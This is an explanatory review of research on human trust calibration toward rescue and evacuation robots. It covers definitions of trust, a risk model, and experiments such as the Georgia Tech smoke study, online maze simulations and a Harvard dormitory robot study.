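# How disaster victims and responders calibrate trust in rescue robots

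## What does it mean to trust a rescue robot the right amount?

Rescue robots search for, guide, reach or carry people during fires, earthquakes, floods and other emergencies. Search teams first seriously tested them in 2001, in the rubble of the World Trade Center, and have used them in other disasters since. Guide robots lead people to an exit or point the way. Rubble crawlers, which are small tracked or snake-like vehicles with a camera and a lamp, enter gaps too narrow or unstable for a human searcher. Legged robots climb stairs and step over debris that would stop a wheeled robot. Drones survey flooded streets and damaged roofs from above, and casualty carriers lift or drag the wounded out of danger. Many of these robots work by teleoperation, with a person controlling them from a distance, while others do part of the job on their own.

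All rescue robots fail sometimes. A guide robot can lead a group toward the fire, and a drone can fly over a survivor without detecting anyone. The people around the robot have to decide how far to depend on it, often within seconds and with little information. They may die if they depend on a bad robot or walk away from a good one.

### Who depends on the robot

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) lists five roles a person can have toward a robot: supervisor, operator, mechanic or programmer, peer, and bystander. An incident commander, who runs the whole response, is a supervisor, and a drone pilot is an operator. Evacuees and people trapped under rubble do not fit any of these roles well. They are not part of the robot's team, but they are more than bystanders, because their lives may depend on what the robot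 does.

These people differ in how much of the robot they can see and whether they can overrule it. The table gives the typical case.

| Person | What they see of the robot | What they can do if they doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuee | Its body, its lights or signs, the direction it takes | Follow it or go another way |
| Trapped or injured person | A lamp, a camera, perhaps a voice | Answer or stay silent; often they cannot move away |
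| Bystander | Its outside, usually with no account of its task | Step aside, help it or block it |
| Operator | Video, sensor readings, a control screen | Stop it or take over |
| Incident commander | Pictures and reports that operators pass on | Withdraw it or send people to check |

An operator who has trusted a robot too much can still press stop. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) argue in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that an evacuee is in a fundamentally different position, with no control over the robot and a choice to make, in physical danger, between its directions and their own intuition. The evacuee can turn back halfway, but by then may have too little time left to escape the fire.

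### Two definitions of trust

Research on trust in machines began with autopilots, factory controllers and similar automation. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Trust isn't needed if the outcome is certain or nothing is at stake.

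Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that forms from a person's beliefs about the machine. The attitude leads to an intention and then to behaviour, which they call reliance. Other factors can interrupt this sequence at any step. For instance, an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

Wagner and colleagues, who ran a series of evacuation experiments with guide robots, wanted a definition of trust that a robot could compute with, so they replaced attitude with belief and vulnerability with risk. They define trust as a person's belief that the robot will act to reduce a risk the person has accepted by depending on it. Trust differs from following, which means doing what the robot directs regardless of what one believes about it.

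Wagner and colleagues set out the conditions under which a situation calls for trust. The outcome must depend on what the robot does if the person follows it, but not if the person declines. Going alone must be worse than following a good robot but better than following a bad one. Finally, the person must think it likely enough that the robot will do its part. To test whether ordinary people share this idea of trust, the researchers had 128 online volunteers read short stories about investing, hiring and finding a way out, and asked whether the choice in each story showed trust. When a story met the conditions, 93% of answers said that it did. When a story did not meet them, 34% of answers still said so, and the researchers point in particular to stories in which the person had no control over the outcome.

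Under the strict conditions, a disaster victim pinned under concrete who can neither leave nor send the robot away is not trusting it, even if they are glad it is there. Nor is an evacuee who follows a robot without having noticed another exit. An onlooker would call this trust, but the evacuee has made no choice. Wagner and colleagues hold that trust requires a person to recognise an alternative, though they acknowledge borderline cases, such as an alternative that social pressure makes hard to take.

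### Risk, and the right amount of trust

The same framework has a formula for the risk that a person runs by depending on the robot:

R(x) = Σ L(x, y) · p(y)

Here x is the person's choice, for example to follow, and y is what the robot does. L is the loss from that combination, and p is the probability that the robot does y. The sum covers everything the robot might do. If the only bad outcome is a wrong turn, the sum is the loss from a wrong turn times its probability. θ measures how averse the person is to this type of risk at this moment, since someone who readily risks money may refuse any risk of injury. The person compares the sum with θ and depends on the robot if the risk is tolerable.

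Wagner and colleagues stress that people decide whether to rely on a robot based on the risk they perceive. Every encounter with a robot therefore has a perceived R and an actual R, and the remaining terms depend on the gap between them. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the robot is at this task in these conditions. Overtrust is relying on a robot because one underestimates how likely it is to fail (p), how much loss a failure would cause (L), or both. Undertrust is ignoring or switching off a robot that would have helped.

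The numbers in this example are invented. An evacuee knows a way out that is safe 80% of the time, but a guide robot points in another direction. Suppose a wrong route does the same harm, L, whoever chose it. The expected harm is 0.20 × L for going alone and (1 − p) × L for following the robot, where p is the chance that the robot is right. Following the robot is better only if it is right more than 80% of the time.

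If the robot is right 60% of the time but the evacuee believes it is right 95% of the time, the perceived risk of following it is 0.05 × L, a quarter of the risk of going alone, so the evacuee follows. The actual risk is 0.40 × L, so overtrust has reduced the evacuee's chance of safety from 80% to 60%. With undertrust, the robot is right 95% of the time but the evacuee believes it is right only 60% of the time. The evacuee stays with the familiar route and has an 80% chance of safety instead of 95%.

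Misjudging a robot's reliability matters only when it leads someone to make the wrong choice about following it. Suppose an evacuee would be right 80% of the time alone, and the robot is right 85% of the time. An evacuee who believes the robot is right 95% of the time still makes the correct choice by following it, while one who believes it is right less than 80% of the time wrongly ignores it. The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the robot's mistakes lead to a dead-end corridor and do twice as much harm as the evacuee's own, the robot must be right more than 90% of the time to be worth following. An evacuee who correctly judges its reliability at 85% but doesn't know about the dead end still overtrusts it. A bad outcome does not prove that anyone trusted too much, because a robot that is right 90% of the time will still mislead about one in ten of the groups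 that are right to follow it.

Real cases are harder to classify because the true probabilities are unknown. Lee and See cite a clear case of overtrust, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Hancock and colleagues describe a less clear case, that of SWORD, an armed reconnaissance robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in danger. Its reliability in combat therefore stayed unknown, so their refusal may have been undertrust or good sense.

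The phrase "at this task in these conditions" is an important part of the definition of calibrated trust. Lee and See distinguish the overall match between trust and capability from two finer qualities, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. A person who trusts a robot that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A crawler may drive well but detect bodies badly. A guide robot that finds its way in a bright lobby may get lost in smoke, and an evacuee who expects it to be right 95% of the time in smoke because it was in the lobby makes the same mistake as in the illustration.

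A person needs information to adjust trust that finely, and Lee and See sort it into three kinds: how the machine has performed, how it works, and what purpose its designers built it for. An operator with months of practice can draw on all three. An evacuee who meets a guide robot in a corridor knows mainly its purpose, from a sign on its body, and has perhaps watched it perform for a minute. Lee and See report that trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile.

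### How researchers measure trust

Trust is a state of mind, so researchers have to infer it. Most use questionnaires, given before or after the encounter, in which people rate how reliable or dependable the robot seems. In evacuation studies, researchers instead count how many people follow the robot. Studies of operators often use intervention as a sign of trust because, as Hancock and colleagues note, operators step in sooner when they trust a robot less. A few laboratories also record brain activity, heart rate or eye movements.

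Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sorted these methods by the part of trust each one measures. Questionnaires can record how trustworthy a machine seems, how trusting the person is in general, and the person's attitude while using the machine. Behaviour shows how much risk the person actually takes. A questionnaire and a count of the people who follow a robot can therefore give different results even when both are accurate.

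How much people trust automation often doesn't match how much they depend on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. In experiments by Wagner and colleagues, online volunteers had to leave a simulated maze quickly to earn a one-dollar bonus. After a robot had guided them badly, many said they trusted it less but chose it again for the next maze, commenting that a poor guide was better than none. When the researchers presented the task as an emergency, in which the volunteer's character would die if it missed the exit, a single failure reduced following by about half, compared with only 30% when the bonus was at stake. The larger reduction roughly matched the drop in reported trust. The agreement between the two measures therefore depends on what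 people think they stand to lose, and no experiment can put them in real danger.

People also follow robots for reasons other than trust. They may not notice an alternative, or may want to save effort. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants obeyed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science.

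Questionnaires also have weaknesses. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (2026) points out that ratings given after a task can be biased by its outcome and miss rapid changes during it. People also infer their trust from what they did. In a 2016 experiment with a guide robot and artificial smoke, 81% of the volunteers questioned indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it, which adds little to the observation that they followed it.

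The wording of the questions also makes measurements of trust noisier. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 articles on trust in robots and found that ten did not define trust. Nine used questions written for that particular study, and seven used a validated scale.

Calibration is harder to measure than trust because it requires knowing how good the robot is as well as what people think of it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on attempts to bring people's trust into line with a system's abilities. Researchers usually compare groups and count calibration as successful if people trust the more reliable system more. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this shows only whether people rank the systems correctly. In the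 evacuation example, volunteers might believe the 60% reliable robot is 85% reliable and the 95% reliable robot is 99% reliable. They would rank the two correctly but still follow both.

A better test compares what people do with what a well-informed person would do, and counts departures in either direction. In one such study, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could hand any image to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability to calculate how many images it made sense to hand over, so a participant who delegated 18 counted as overtrusting and one who delegated 10 as undertrusting. Only 18 of the 96 papers in the survey used a behavioural measure of this sort. Every experiment took place online or in a laboratory rather than in the field, and few recruited experts.

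### What raises trust

Hancock and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis, the best-known attempt to combine the evidence on trust in robots, pooled studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten papers reported correlations, and the factors they examined had a moderate overall correlation with trust of +0.26. The robot's performance, including its reliability and rate of false alarms, correlated with trust at +0.34. Its attributes, such as personality and humanlike looks, correlated at only +0.03, and the characteristics of the human at only +0.09.

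Across eleven experiments, the overall effect was d = +0.71, meaning that trust differed by about 0.7 standard deviations between the conditions compared. Performance was again among the largest contributors, also at +0.71, but that estimate comes from only two studies. The estimate for attributes, +0.47, comes from eight studies and is more stable. The meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest because it included so few studies, although researchers still organise the field by its division into robot, human and environment.

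A 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the same three categories and found significant influences in all of them, including the human category, where there had seemed to be almost none ten years earlier. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, gives the update's correlations as 0.60 for robot performance, 0.45 for robot attributes, and between 0.17 and 0.27 for the human and environmental factors. The larger body of work has strengthened the evidence that performance matters, while appearance and manner matter much more than they seemed to in the early correlations.

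In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) examined what people risked in studies from 2011 to 2020. They distinguished four situations: relying on a robot of unknown competence, giving it personal information, playing against it for money, and standing close to a large, heavy machine. Gains in trust were most likely in studies where people had to rely on a robot without knowing how well it would perform, as most disaster victims must. This finding is tentative because the statistical model comparing the four situations gave no significant result.

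None of these averages measures calibration. A correlation of 0.60 between performance and trust means that people tend to trust better robots more, but it would still be 0.60 if every trust rating were thirty points too high.

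## Do people follow a guide robot that has just failed?

Whether people follow a guide robot that has just made a mistake has depended on where researchers ran the experiment. In emergencies simulated on a computer screen, about half of the volunteers abandoned a robot after a single failure. In a real building with artificial smoke in the corridor, all 13 volunteers who had seen the robot lose its way a few minutes earlier still followed it. These experiments all tested volunteers in simulated emergencies, not disaster victims.

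### The smoke experiment

Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported the smoke experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The team, which included Howard and Wagner, expected the result to fit Howard and Wagner's account of trust as a judgement about risk. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them there would be an emergency. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes each step.

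Each volunteer met a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", that was supposed to lead them to a meeting room. The robot seemed to drive itself, but a hidden researcher controlled it. This method, called Wizard-of-Oz, let the researchers decide exactly how well the robot performed. In the main study, it took 13 people straight to the meeting room. It led another 13 into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it found the right one.

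The volunteer then sat in the meeting room with the door closed, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the corridor outside with non-toxic artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit in red, with its white arms pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could instead leave through the door they had used to enter the building, and exit signs marked the way to it.

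All 26 people in the main study followed the robot. Wagner and colleagues had predicted that those who had seen it go in circles would not follow it, because they would think another failure too likely. Most subjects reported that they had recognised the earlier mistake, so the result cannot be explained simply by their having missed it.

Following the robot also went against evacuees' tendency to leave through the door they came in by, which Wagner notes in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Robinette and Howard (2012), in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, describe an earlier experiment by Benthorn in which volunteers heard an alarm through headsets and had to leave an Ikea store. They preferred the front entrance even when they could see a closed emergency exit nearby, but were more likely to use an emergency exit if its door was open and they could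 see outdoors. None of the 42 volunteers at Georgia Tech evacuated without a robot, so nobody knows how many would have used the back exit anyway, but this research suggests that few would have.

The main study had only 13 people in each group, so it can rule out a large effect of the robot's failure but not a small one. If the detour had cut the rate of following from 100% to 50%, the chance that all 13 people would still follow would be 0.5 to the power of 13, or about 1 in 8,000. If it had cut the rate to 85%, that chance would be about 12%.

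It is harder to say whether these 26 people overtrusted the robot. It pointed them to a real exit, so following it did them no harm. It had been bad at finding a meeting room, but someone could reasonably think that an emergency robot would know where the exits were. In the main study, though, people who had seen a poor guide made the same choices as people who had seen a good one. If they followed the robot because they trusted it, their trust had poor resolution, in Lee and See's term.

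### What happened when the failure was more obvious

After everyone in the main study had followed the robot, the researchers tried three further conditions on the other 16 volunteers. For several people, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them that it had broken down. Wagner gives the size of every group except this one, which must have had the remaining five people. For others, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, when it pointed them to a dark room that was blocked by furniture and had no visible exit.

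| Condition | Volunteers | How the robot performed |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 13 | It drove straight to the meeting room |
| Circuitous | 13 | It entered the wrong room and circled twice |
| Broken | 5 | An experimenter declared it broken |
| Immobilised | 5 | It stopped moving |
| Incorrect guidance | 6 | In the emergency, it pointed to the dark, blocked room |

In an interview for R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main study were among the 37, so the 16 people in the three extra conditions must have included 11 who followed the robot, the two who waited and the three who took the marked exit.

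Some of these volunteers did respond to the more obvious failures. All five of the 42 participants who did not follow the robot were among these 16. If the type of failure had made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 200. However, the researchers added the extra conditions after the main study, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Groups of five or six are also too small to show which failure mattered most.

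The dark room is the most worrying condition because following the robot there was plainly a mistake. The Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that some of the subjects followed the robot's directions toward the room, but also that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that a majority of the people in this condition, so at least four of the six, did not leave by the way they had entered. At most two of the three people who used the marked exit can therefore have come from this group, so at least one must have walked away from a robot that had stopped moving or that an experimenter had declared broken.

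This condition gives the experiment's clearest evidence of overtrust, but it comes from only six people. Robinette said that all of the volunteers followed the robot regardless of its earlier performance. That is true of the 26 volunteers in the main study, but not of all 42.

A later summary by Wagner and colleagues gives different totals. They report that 27 of the 29 people who experienced a failure (93%) followed the robot or stood by it, as did all 13 who saw no failure. The 29 are the 13 people with the circuitous robot and the 16 in the extra conditions. The percentage is so high because it includes people who waited beside the robot as well as those who followed it.

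The two sets of figures differ by one person. Robinette's count implies that 24 of the 29 people followed and two waited, which makes 26 instead of 27 and lowers the share from 93% to 90%. Counting only the people who went where the robot pointed makes a bigger difference, lowering the share who followed after a failure to 83% (24 of 29).

Waiting beside a robot in a smoky corridor is also dangerous, so it makes sense to count people who waited as depending on the robot too much. It makes less sense to count them as obeying it, because someone who stayed put, especially in the dark-room condition, may have doubted the robot's directions and still hoped for better ones.

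### The same question on a screen

Before the smoke experiment, the Georgia Tech group had studied guide robots in computer simulations. In the 2012 study, Robinette and Howard sent 15 male students through a simulated fire in a shopping mall. Each student completed six scenarios with a robot and one without. All 15 followed the robot at least twice, and five followed it every time. Four said they lost trust in the robot when it passed a clearly marked exit for a more distant one. The robot in the smoke experiment also directed people away from a marked exit, but nobody in the main study abandoned the robot.

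The group then tested failure directly in the maze experiments mentioned earlier. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited 106 people online for one experiment and 129 for another. Each person steered through two different mazes that resembled office corridors. Before each maze, they chose whether to have a robot guide them, and afterward they answered questions about that choice, including whether they had trusted the robot.

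In the first experiment, volunteers could earn a one-dollar bonus if they got out within 30 seconds. After that the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers asked volunteers to act as they would in a real emergency. They saw an on-screen instruction to leave the building, and a clock counted down from 60 seconds. Volunteers survived only if they found the exit in time.

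The robot behaved in one of three ways:

- The efficient robot went straight to the exit, which took about 30 seconds.
- The circuitous robot tried several wrong routes and reached the exit after about 90 seconds, too late for either the bonus or survival.
- The incorrect robot went straight to a corner with no exit and stopped there.

The researchers had tried other failures in pilot studies but rejected them because volunteers took too long to notice that anything was wrong. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The final experiments therefore measured reactions to failures chosen because they were easy to recognise, and people may follow a robot for much longer when its failure is less obvious.

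Robinette and colleagues found that, among the 60 people in each experiment who had chosen the robot for the first maze and received poor guidance, reported trust fell by 53% in both experiments. Use of the robot fell by about half with survival at stake and by 30% with only the bonus at stake. The type of failure made no real difference. In the bonus experiment, 21 of 30 people chose the robot again after circuitous guidance, and 21 of 30 did so after incorrect guidance. In the survival experiment, the numbers were 15 and 16.

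The comparison with people who had an efficient robot is more informative than the drop alone. When the bonus was at stake, 25 of 30 people chose the efficient robot again, compared with 42 of 60 who had had a bad one. Some of those who gave up an efficient robot had no complaint about it and just wanted to try the maze themselves. The failure therefore accounts for only 13 percentage points, a gap that Robinette and colleagues found could be due to chance. When survival was at stake, 29 of 30 people stayed with the efficient robot and 31 of 60 stayed with a bad one, a gap of about 45 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

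Higher stakes probably made people respond more strongly to the failure, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. In the survival version, the robot had waving arms and signs identifying it as an emergency robot, which the robot in the bonus version lacked. The survival instructions also described the setting as a building instead of a maze. Because the versions were separate experiments with separately recruited participants, the difference in responses may not be due to the stakes alone.

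The online volunteers were also warier from the start than people in the main study, none of whom turned the robot down in the smoke. In the bonus experiment, 85% accepted the robot for the first maze, when they knew nothing about it, but only 70% did in the survival experiment. Many people in the survival experiment told Robinette and colleagues that they were unwilling to let their survival depend on a machine. The figures for the second maze leave out the 39 people who turned the robot down at the start of the survival experiment.

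These experiments show calibration more clearly than the main smoke study because a bad robot in the first maze was always bad in the second. The researchers had told volunteers in the survival version that about half of people got out without a robot. The 31 people who chose a bad robot again therefore gave up a roughly even chance of escape to follow a guide that was certain to fail, although they could not have known this and a few expected it to do better the second time. At least 13 of the 31 said they were curious, which is an unlikely reason to follow a robot in a real fire, so these on-screen experiments may exaggerate how many people would return to a guide that had failed them.

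### The virtual office

The group had also run an online experiment in a simulated office, which was more like the Georgia Tech building than the maze was. Wagner and colleagues describe how a robot met each volunteer at the entrance and led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a needlessly long route. After the volunteer completed a short survey, an emergency began, and the robot returned to ask whether they wanted it to guide them to an exit. According to Wagner, 114 people took part and were paid $2 each. Those whose robot had taken the long route were much less likely to follow it and reported trusting it much less. The group later used the same simulation to test whether an apology could restore people's trust.

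The smoke experiment was an attempt to recreate the virtual office study in a real building, so the two are easier to compare with each other than with the maze. In both, a robot led someone to a room, the person filled in a survey, an alarm went off, and the person had to choose a way out. The robot's earlier mistake in both was a detour that wasted some time before there was any danger, whereas its mistake in the maze made people lose their bonus or their simulated life. The detour deterred many people from following the robot in the virtual office but nobody in the smoke experiment.

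The online experiment does not exactly match the smoke experiment. The online robot asked people whether they wanted its help, while the robot in the smoke experiment only pointed. The online volunteers were probably at home, while those in the smoke experiment were mostly students who had met the robot in person.

### How large the conflict is

The table shows how many people followed the robot in each experiment with head counts. The last row uses Robinette's figures and counts only people who went where the robot pointed.

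| Experiment | After good guidance | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maze on a screen, bonus at stake | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Maze on a screen, survival at stake | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Smoke in a real building, main study | 13 of 13 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| Smoke in a real building, all failures | 13 of 13 (100%) | 24 of 29 (83%) |

In on-screen simulations of an emergency, a single failure halved the share of people who followed the robot, but about half still followed it. In physical experiments with smoke, failure made no difference in the main study and only a modest one when the researchers added more obvious failures. In neither kind of experiment did a clear majority stop following the robot.

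The conflict is surprising partly because simulations had worked well for this group before. While designing the robot, the researchers tested whether people could understand its directions, using simulated robots, robots seen remotely and robots in the same room, with 368 participants in all. Wagner reports that the three methods gave consistent results. For example, a robot's movement alone did not make its directions clear, but several arms did. On-screen tests were evidently good enough to show whether people understood a guide robot, but they poorly predicted whether people would follow one that had failed.

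A 2015 study by Salem and colleagues, cited by Wagner and colleagues, gives the smoke result some support. Participants noticed that a physical robot was faulty but still carried out its odd requests after it had made errors. However, the study did not involve an emergency, and an odd request is different from a direction to an exit.

Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that their maze results conflict with those of the smoke experiment, and say it is difficult to know which setting is closer to a real emergency. The maze study had many more participants, recruited online and more varied than a group of students, but they were presumably safe at home. The volunteers in the smoke experiment could see and smell the smoke and had a real robot in front of them, but they rated the emergency low for realism, and several said they had treated the danger as part of the experiment. The smoke experiment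 is physically closer to a fire, but its subjects may not have behaved as they would in one.

### Whether anyone has repeated it

Nobody appears to have repeated the physical experiment with a robot that fails before the alarm, so the finding that an earlier failure makes little difference rests on a few dozen people at one university. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, found only one human evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his own group's work. Boukas and colleagues ran it in 2015 to see whether a robot could speed up a simulated evacuation. The robot led about 12% of the evacuees to follow its guidance, far below the rate in the smoke experiment, but they were moving in a crowd, and the experiment didn't test how people respond to an earlier mistake.

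Wagner argues in the same review that researchers cannot assume that laboratory results will carry over to a real emergency, and that evacuation simulations need support from experiments with real robots. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, calls such experiments daunting. Subjects know they are in an experiment, so it is hard to stage a convincing emergency. The researchers were therefore developing a virtual reality system in which a headset surrounds the person with the simulated building. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, also built a virtual reality testbed because they considered the logistics of a realistic crisis prohibitive. A headset can record details that a count of followers misses, such as how far people stay from the robot.

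The closest physical follow-up is *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), on which Wagner also worked. The researchers set off a smoke alarm during what their 112 subjects thought was a different experiment. A robot then offered to lead them to a farther, less familiar exit, and 95% followed it. This confirms, with many more people than the 2016 experiment, that most volunteers in a real building will follow a robot away from the exit they know. The study compared people alone with people in groups, and one approach to designing the robot with another. It was not designed to compare a robot that had failed with one that had not, so it does not show whether people would still follow a robot after watching it get lost.

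## Why do people obey a robot in one emergency and ignore it in another?

People seem to judge a robot more strictly when they have an obvious alternative to following it. In the main smoke study, all 13 people whose robot had just lost its way still followed it. In a later simulation, only 12% followed a robot with a similar record when a crowd was running in the opposite direction. Having an alternative probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since researchers have also pointed to stress, obedience, and disbelief in the danger. The evacuation studies all used volunteers in simulated emergencies.

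### Whether the volunteers noticed another way out

Wagner and colleagues report that many volunteers in the smoke experiment did not notice the exit sign and paid attention almost entirely to the robot. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that only a third noticed the door they had come in by. Someone who sees only the robot's way out has no alternative to compare it with, so it makes little difference that the robot got lost earlier. Such a person is following the robot without trusting it, according to the definition used by Wagner and colleagues, who accept that the role of trust in this experiment is open to debate.

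Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may have narrowed the volunteers' attention to the most obvious route, the one the robot pointed to. They cite research showing that people in emergencies become passive and will accept most instructions, perhaps because of stress hormones. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) cites a model by Leach in which about 75% of people do nothing at the start of a disaster. A brightly lit robot pointing down a corridor would give such people a clear instruction when they had no plan of their own.

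However, the volunteers may not have been very stressed. They rated the emergency low for realism, and some who saw and smelled the smoke said they did not feel in immediate danger. Stress and disbelief are therefore competing explanations, at least for any one volunteer's behavior.

Attention can also narrow without fear. Washburn and colleagues had undergraduates follow a package delivery robot through a university library while an experimenter secretly controlled it. On one route, the robot stopped in front of an emergency exit, and participants had to look for the office where the package belonged. When the robot communicated only by sounds, participants noticed the exit, just to their right, in 6 of 14 trials. When it spoke, they noticed it in none of 6. There were too few trials to be confident that speech made the difference. Still, most participants missed a marked exit beside them,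 although there was no alarm or smoke.

If volunteers didn't notice the marked exit, that would explain why the robot's earlier mistake made no difference to them. But if a third of the volunteers did notice it, some of those people must have followed the robot anyway, because at most three of the 42 left that way.

The experiment in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* should help answer this question. The robot first tells volunteers that they may leave a building by any exit, then has them lead it out through one they choose. In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. A gunman then enters, or a fire fills the building with smoke, and the robot leads the volunteers away from clearly marked exits. The headset tracks eye movements, so the researchers can check whether people who follow the robot have looked at an exit sign.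 They predicted that people would tend to follow even an unreliable robot, but the experiment was still running when they described it in 2022.

### Whether they thought the danger was staged

Several volunteers in the smoke experiment explained away the danger as part of the study. They could reasonably assume that a university would not lead them into a real fire, so following a bad robot would only mean a longer walk. Their perceived loss, L in the risk formula, was close to zero, so they could have followed the robot without believing that it was reliable.

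Disbelief alone does not explain the result. The online volunteers in the maze experiments were in no danger either, but about half of them abandoned a bad robot when their character's survival was at stake. A countdown and a clear rule about who survives may influence people more than a smoky corridor they believe to be harmless. Wagner and colleagues add that volunteers followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic, but this is weak evidence against disbelief. Everyone in the main study followed the robot, so it could not have shown a difference between volunteers.

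Agreeing to take part in an experiment may make people more compliant. Washburn and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Freedman and Fraser, who asked housewives to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to classify household products. Those who had answered a short telephone survey three days earlier were twice as likely to agree. Washburn and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. People can reduce this discomfort by viewing what they agreed to more favourably, which makes a larger request easier to accept. Someone who has volunteered for a robot study has already agreed to a small request, and may then find it harder to refuse the robot.

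This does not explain the difference between the smoke and maze experiments, because the online volunteers had also agreed to take part. People may find it easier to stop cooperating with a program on a screen than with researchers they have just met, but none of these experiments tested that.

Cognitive dissonance better explains why most of the smoke volunteers said afterwards that they trusted the robot. They may have inferred that they trusted it because they had followed it. People do not always make this inference. In the maze experiment with a bonus, many followed the robot again but reported trusting it less. They could say that a poor guide was better than none, so they may not have needed trust to explain their choice.

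### Whether people treat robots as authorities

The robot in the smoke experiment had an "Emergency Guide Robot" sign that lit up during the evacuation. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) notes that several volunteers gave the sign as a reason for following the robot. They may have treated it like a fire warden, whom people obey without asking about the warden's record. Wagner argues that evacuation robots should look and act like authority figures because people may not comply otherwise.

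Booth and colleagues tested whether people would defer to a robot outside an emergency. In March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot, controlled by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it through. The 108 people who met the robot, mostly students, had not agreed beforehand to join a study, so commitment to one cannot explain their behaviour.

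| Robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot apparently delivering cookies, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people who were alone refused to let the plain robot in, and many said they did not know what it was for. When it carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, most people let it in. An apparent purpose made a large difference, while being a robot did not give it authority. The sign on the guide robot would have had a similar effect, and people can reasonably treat such a sign as some evidence of what the robot can do.

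In the dormitory study's best-known finding, people helped the robot through the door in 13 of the 15 encounters in which someone mentioned that it might be a bomb. They helped in only 29 of the 57 encounters (51%) in which nobody mentioned a bomb. The difference was not statistically significant, so Booth and colleagues call it a trend. Wagner and colleagues describe the 15 bomb-related encounters as 15 people, but seven of those encounters involved groups.

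The interviews may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers asked people who helped what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked people who refused why they refused. Those who helped were therefore more likely to mention a passing thought about a bomb. Still, the study shows that some people will help a robot despite a serious suspicion about it. Booth and colleagues suggest that these people may have assumed someone else would deal with the threat, especially in a building with security staff.

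People will also carry out odd requests. In the 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, 27 of 40 participants poured orange juice on a plant when a home robot asked them to. Washburn and colleagues report that none of them gave the robot's authority as a reason. According to Booth and colleagues, though, the participants were less likely to do things they could not undo, and nobody carried out a request that breached digital privacy. Leaving by an unfamiliar exit during what may be a drill is more like pouring juice on a plant than breaching someone's privacy.

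In the library experiment, nobody opened an emergency exit when the delivery robot stopped in front of it. Washburn and colleagues conclude that this was not overtrust, but the participants may have failed to understand the request instead of refusing it. The robot had only made a sound, and participants who waited with it for a minute were unsure what they were supposed to do. In a separate test, people did not understand that they were supposed to open a door unless the robot said so. When the robot bumped into the emergency exit, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning. As in the smoke experiment's extra conditions, people were more sceptical when the fault was obvious and happening in front of them.

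### Whether people think the robot knows more than they do

Bainbridge and colleagues found in 2011 that people would throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it did so over video. If physical presence makes a robot harder to refuse, that could help explain why people followed a robot more readily in the smoke than on a screen.

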